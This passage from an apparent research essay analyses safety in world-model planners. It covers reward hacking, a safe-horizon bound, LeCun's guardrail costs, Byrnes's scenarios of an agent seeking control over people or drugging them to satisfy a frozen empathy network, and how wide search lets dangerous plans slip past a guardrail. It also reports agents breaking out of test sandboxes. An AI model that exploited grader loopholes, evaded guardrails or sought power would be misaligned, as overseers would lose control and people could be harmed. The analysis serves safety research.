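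In 2022, Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking in the same way, but with two reward functions instead of two models, and proved a similar result. The new theorem covers both. The paper also shows how to rewrite any case of model exploitation as a case of reward hacking, by keeping the real dynamics and constructing a suitable wrong reward. The reverse isn't always possible. For example, if the reward depends only on the action and the policies ignore the state, a wrong model can't mislead because its predictions don't affect the score, although a wrong reward still can.

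Prediction errors and objective errors are less alike in practice than this connection suggests, because a robot with the right goal but a wrong model may still fail harmlessly.

The theorem also doesn't mean that exploitation will be serious. The two misranked policies may have almost the same value, and a planner may never compare them. The paper therefore defines a stricter condition, $\varepsilon$-exploitability, in which the model and reality disagree about two policies and each prefers its own favorite by more than $\varepsilon$. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, this can't happen as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

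$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the factor by which each further step reduces the weight of a reward, and $\delta$ is the model's largest error in the probability of any set of next states. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the safe horizon is $(2 + \sqrt{400})/2 = 11$ steps. A model 100 times as accurate extends the horizon only to 101 steps.

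The paper proves that the bound is tight with a construction that can be pictured as a robot on a ledge. The robot earns 1 for every step it stays on. Gripping is safe and leaning carries a 1% chance per step of falling off permanently, but the model swaps these risks. With an effective horizon of 11, the model values leaning at 11 and gripping at 10, when the true values are 10 and 11. With any longer horizon, the gap between the two values is larger than 1.

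The formula doesn't include search strength, so the guarantee holds however hard the planner searches. A short horizon is therefore a more dependable limit than a small search budget, although it also prevents the planner from finding long detours.

The guarantee barely applies to the latent planners in use now. The theorem covers only finite sets of states and actions. Even if it extended to latent states, a deterministic predictor assigns probability 1 to a single next state, so any error in that state makes $\delta$ equal to 1. The safe horizon then shrinks to $1 + \varepsilon$, which is two steps in the example. The formula also assumes that the reward is correct, so it doesn't protect the visitor's bag.

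### Guardrails in the cost

LeCun sees explicit planning as the solution to AI safety problems. In slides for an April 2026 lecture, LeCun (2026) described systems that find their actions by search, "subject to safety guardrails", with guardrail objectives beside the task objective. In a simple version, the planner would solve

$$\min_{a_1, \dots, a_H} \; c_{\text{task}}(\hat z_H) + \sum_{t=1}^{H} g(\hat z_t),$$

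where $g$ is large for dangerous predicted states, such as a robot arm moving fast near a person.

The case for this design is that a planner can check the consequences of a plan before acting, even in a situation its training never covered. By contrast, LeCun told Manyika, developers can fine-tune a language model for common questions but will always miss others. LeCun said in his lecture at Brown that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

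In an earlier talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" rather than by fine-tuning. In another talk, summarized in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he compared the task to making airplanes safe through careful engineering and regulation.

LeCun has kept to this view since AI agents began breaking out of their test environments. He told Forlini in an interview (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026) that the incidents were "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes. Later that month in Seoul, he said that better system architecture and safety engineering could control such risks, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026). He also told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but an agent that does exactly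 what it is asked can still cause harm if the request is badly specified.

The design leaves open what the guardrails should measure. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* notes that LeCun's 2022 position paper doesn't specify the guardrails, though it predicts that explicit planning will make a system easier to interpret. The most detailed critique, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Steven Byrnes, 2023), focuses on the intrinsic cost, a fixed function in LeCun's design that contains the agent's basic drives.

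LeCun's paper mentions hunger, pain and curiosity as possible drives. Byrnes argues that each would give a capable agent a reason to seek control over people, for instance to make sure they keep its battery charged. Removing these drives wouldn't be enough, because a useful aim such as designing a better solar cell would give the agent similar reasons.

The paper also suggests drives for empathy, such as a low cost when nearby people are happy. Byrnes imagines that developers might build one by having people score video frames for joy, praise and pain, training a network to predict those scores, and freezing the network inside the cost. An agent could then reach a very low cost by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin, as long as they kept thanking it. It could also make videos with odd textures that the network happens to score very highly.

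A frozen network usually makes mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and according to Byrnes, the agent's own search looks for those inputs. A second network, which estimates the future cost of a plan, has the same weakness. Byrnes accepts that a good cost function is possible in principle, since something in human brains produces kindness, but says nobody yet knows how to write one. A reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes changes to the architecture that might help.

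Byrnes's examples involve an agent that understands drugs and video editing, which is far more capable than planners that search over a few seconds of arm movement. But even a simple planner can get a dangerous plan past a good guardrail by trying many plans. Suppose one candidate in ten takes a dangerous shortcut, every shortcut scores higher on the task than every safe plan, and the guardrail has a 99% chance of catching each shortcut, independently of the others.

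| Candidates | Dangerous candidates | Chance that at least one gets past the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 99.996% |

Whenever a dangerous plan gets past the guardrail, the planner chooses it. Weak search provides a margin in this example, but a typical search of 9,000 candidates is enough to eliminate it. If the guardrail always misses the same kind of plan, the number of candidates matters much less, and even a small search is unsafe once it includes one such plan.

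Alexander Turner, whose work on power-seeking dropped the assumption that agents are optimal, objects to any agent in which one part proposes plans and another grades them. If the first part looks only for high grades, it is also looking for plans that the grader overrates. Turner illustrates this with two children. One wants to work hard at school, and the other wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard. They behave alike at first, but as the second child gets cleverer, he finds more ways to earn a high rating without doing the work.

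On this view, a simpler goal doesn't solve the problem, because a grader for petting dogs can have loopholes too. Turner would instead use evaluations during training to produce an agent that cares about the work itself. A latent planner has the structure Turner criticizes. Networks that copy recorded actions, such as Nguyen and colleagues', avoid this particular problem because they don't search for a low predicted cost.

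Turner's argument also includes the best everyday example in support of the first premise. Someone choosing among three research projects may pick the wrong one because of a bad mood, but this is rarely a disaster. The danger grows as the agent considers more plans and more varied ones.

### Whether search will stay weak

Developers have incentives to keep search mild, which supports the third premise. Translation developers used small beams without a rule requiring it, because quality peaked there. Li and colleagues' accepted budgets averaged 30% of the usual budget. Competition might not change this. Turner argues that a maximizer wastes effort defending its own evaluator against its own search, in reply to the worry that an agent that maximizes would beat one that doesn't.

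These incentives work only when stronger search visibly makes results worse. A translation model that outputs nothing gets a very low BLEU score, so its developers notice. A robot that throws out the visitor's bag gets a perfect score on matching the photograph, so its developers have no reason to weaken its search unless somebody checks what happened to the bag. The incentives therefore protect mainly against prediction errors, which are the less dangerous kind.

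Stronger search also helps more when the model is better. When Jia and colleagues degraded the predictor on Push-T, scoring failures replaced search failures, so searching harder could help little. Developers are likely to trust a planner with important work only once its model is good, which is also when stronger search helps most.

High-stakes decisions often also allow more time to search. V-JEPA 2-AC makes 8,000 predictions in 16 seconds on one graphics card because an arm has to keep moving. A planner with a day to decide and 1,000 such cards could make about 43 billion predictions at the same speed. Among that many random plans in the tidy-room example, about four would throw out the bag. Some high-stakes decisions have to be fast, such as a self-driving car's, but a company planning a factory or an army planning a campaign could wait.

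Intractability doesn't rule this out either. A program that can't prove it has found the shortest route through 1,000 cities may still find one that is nearly as short. LeCun calls search "absolutely crucial" and wants to move it into abstract representations, where a planner has fewer details to handle. His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models.

Regulators or customers could require mild search in dangerous settings, for example by capping selection as a quantilizer does. This could keep selection limited even as computing gets cheaper. But the requirement would have to cover the source of the plans as well as the number of rollouts. Otherwise, a developer could comply by moving the selection into training.
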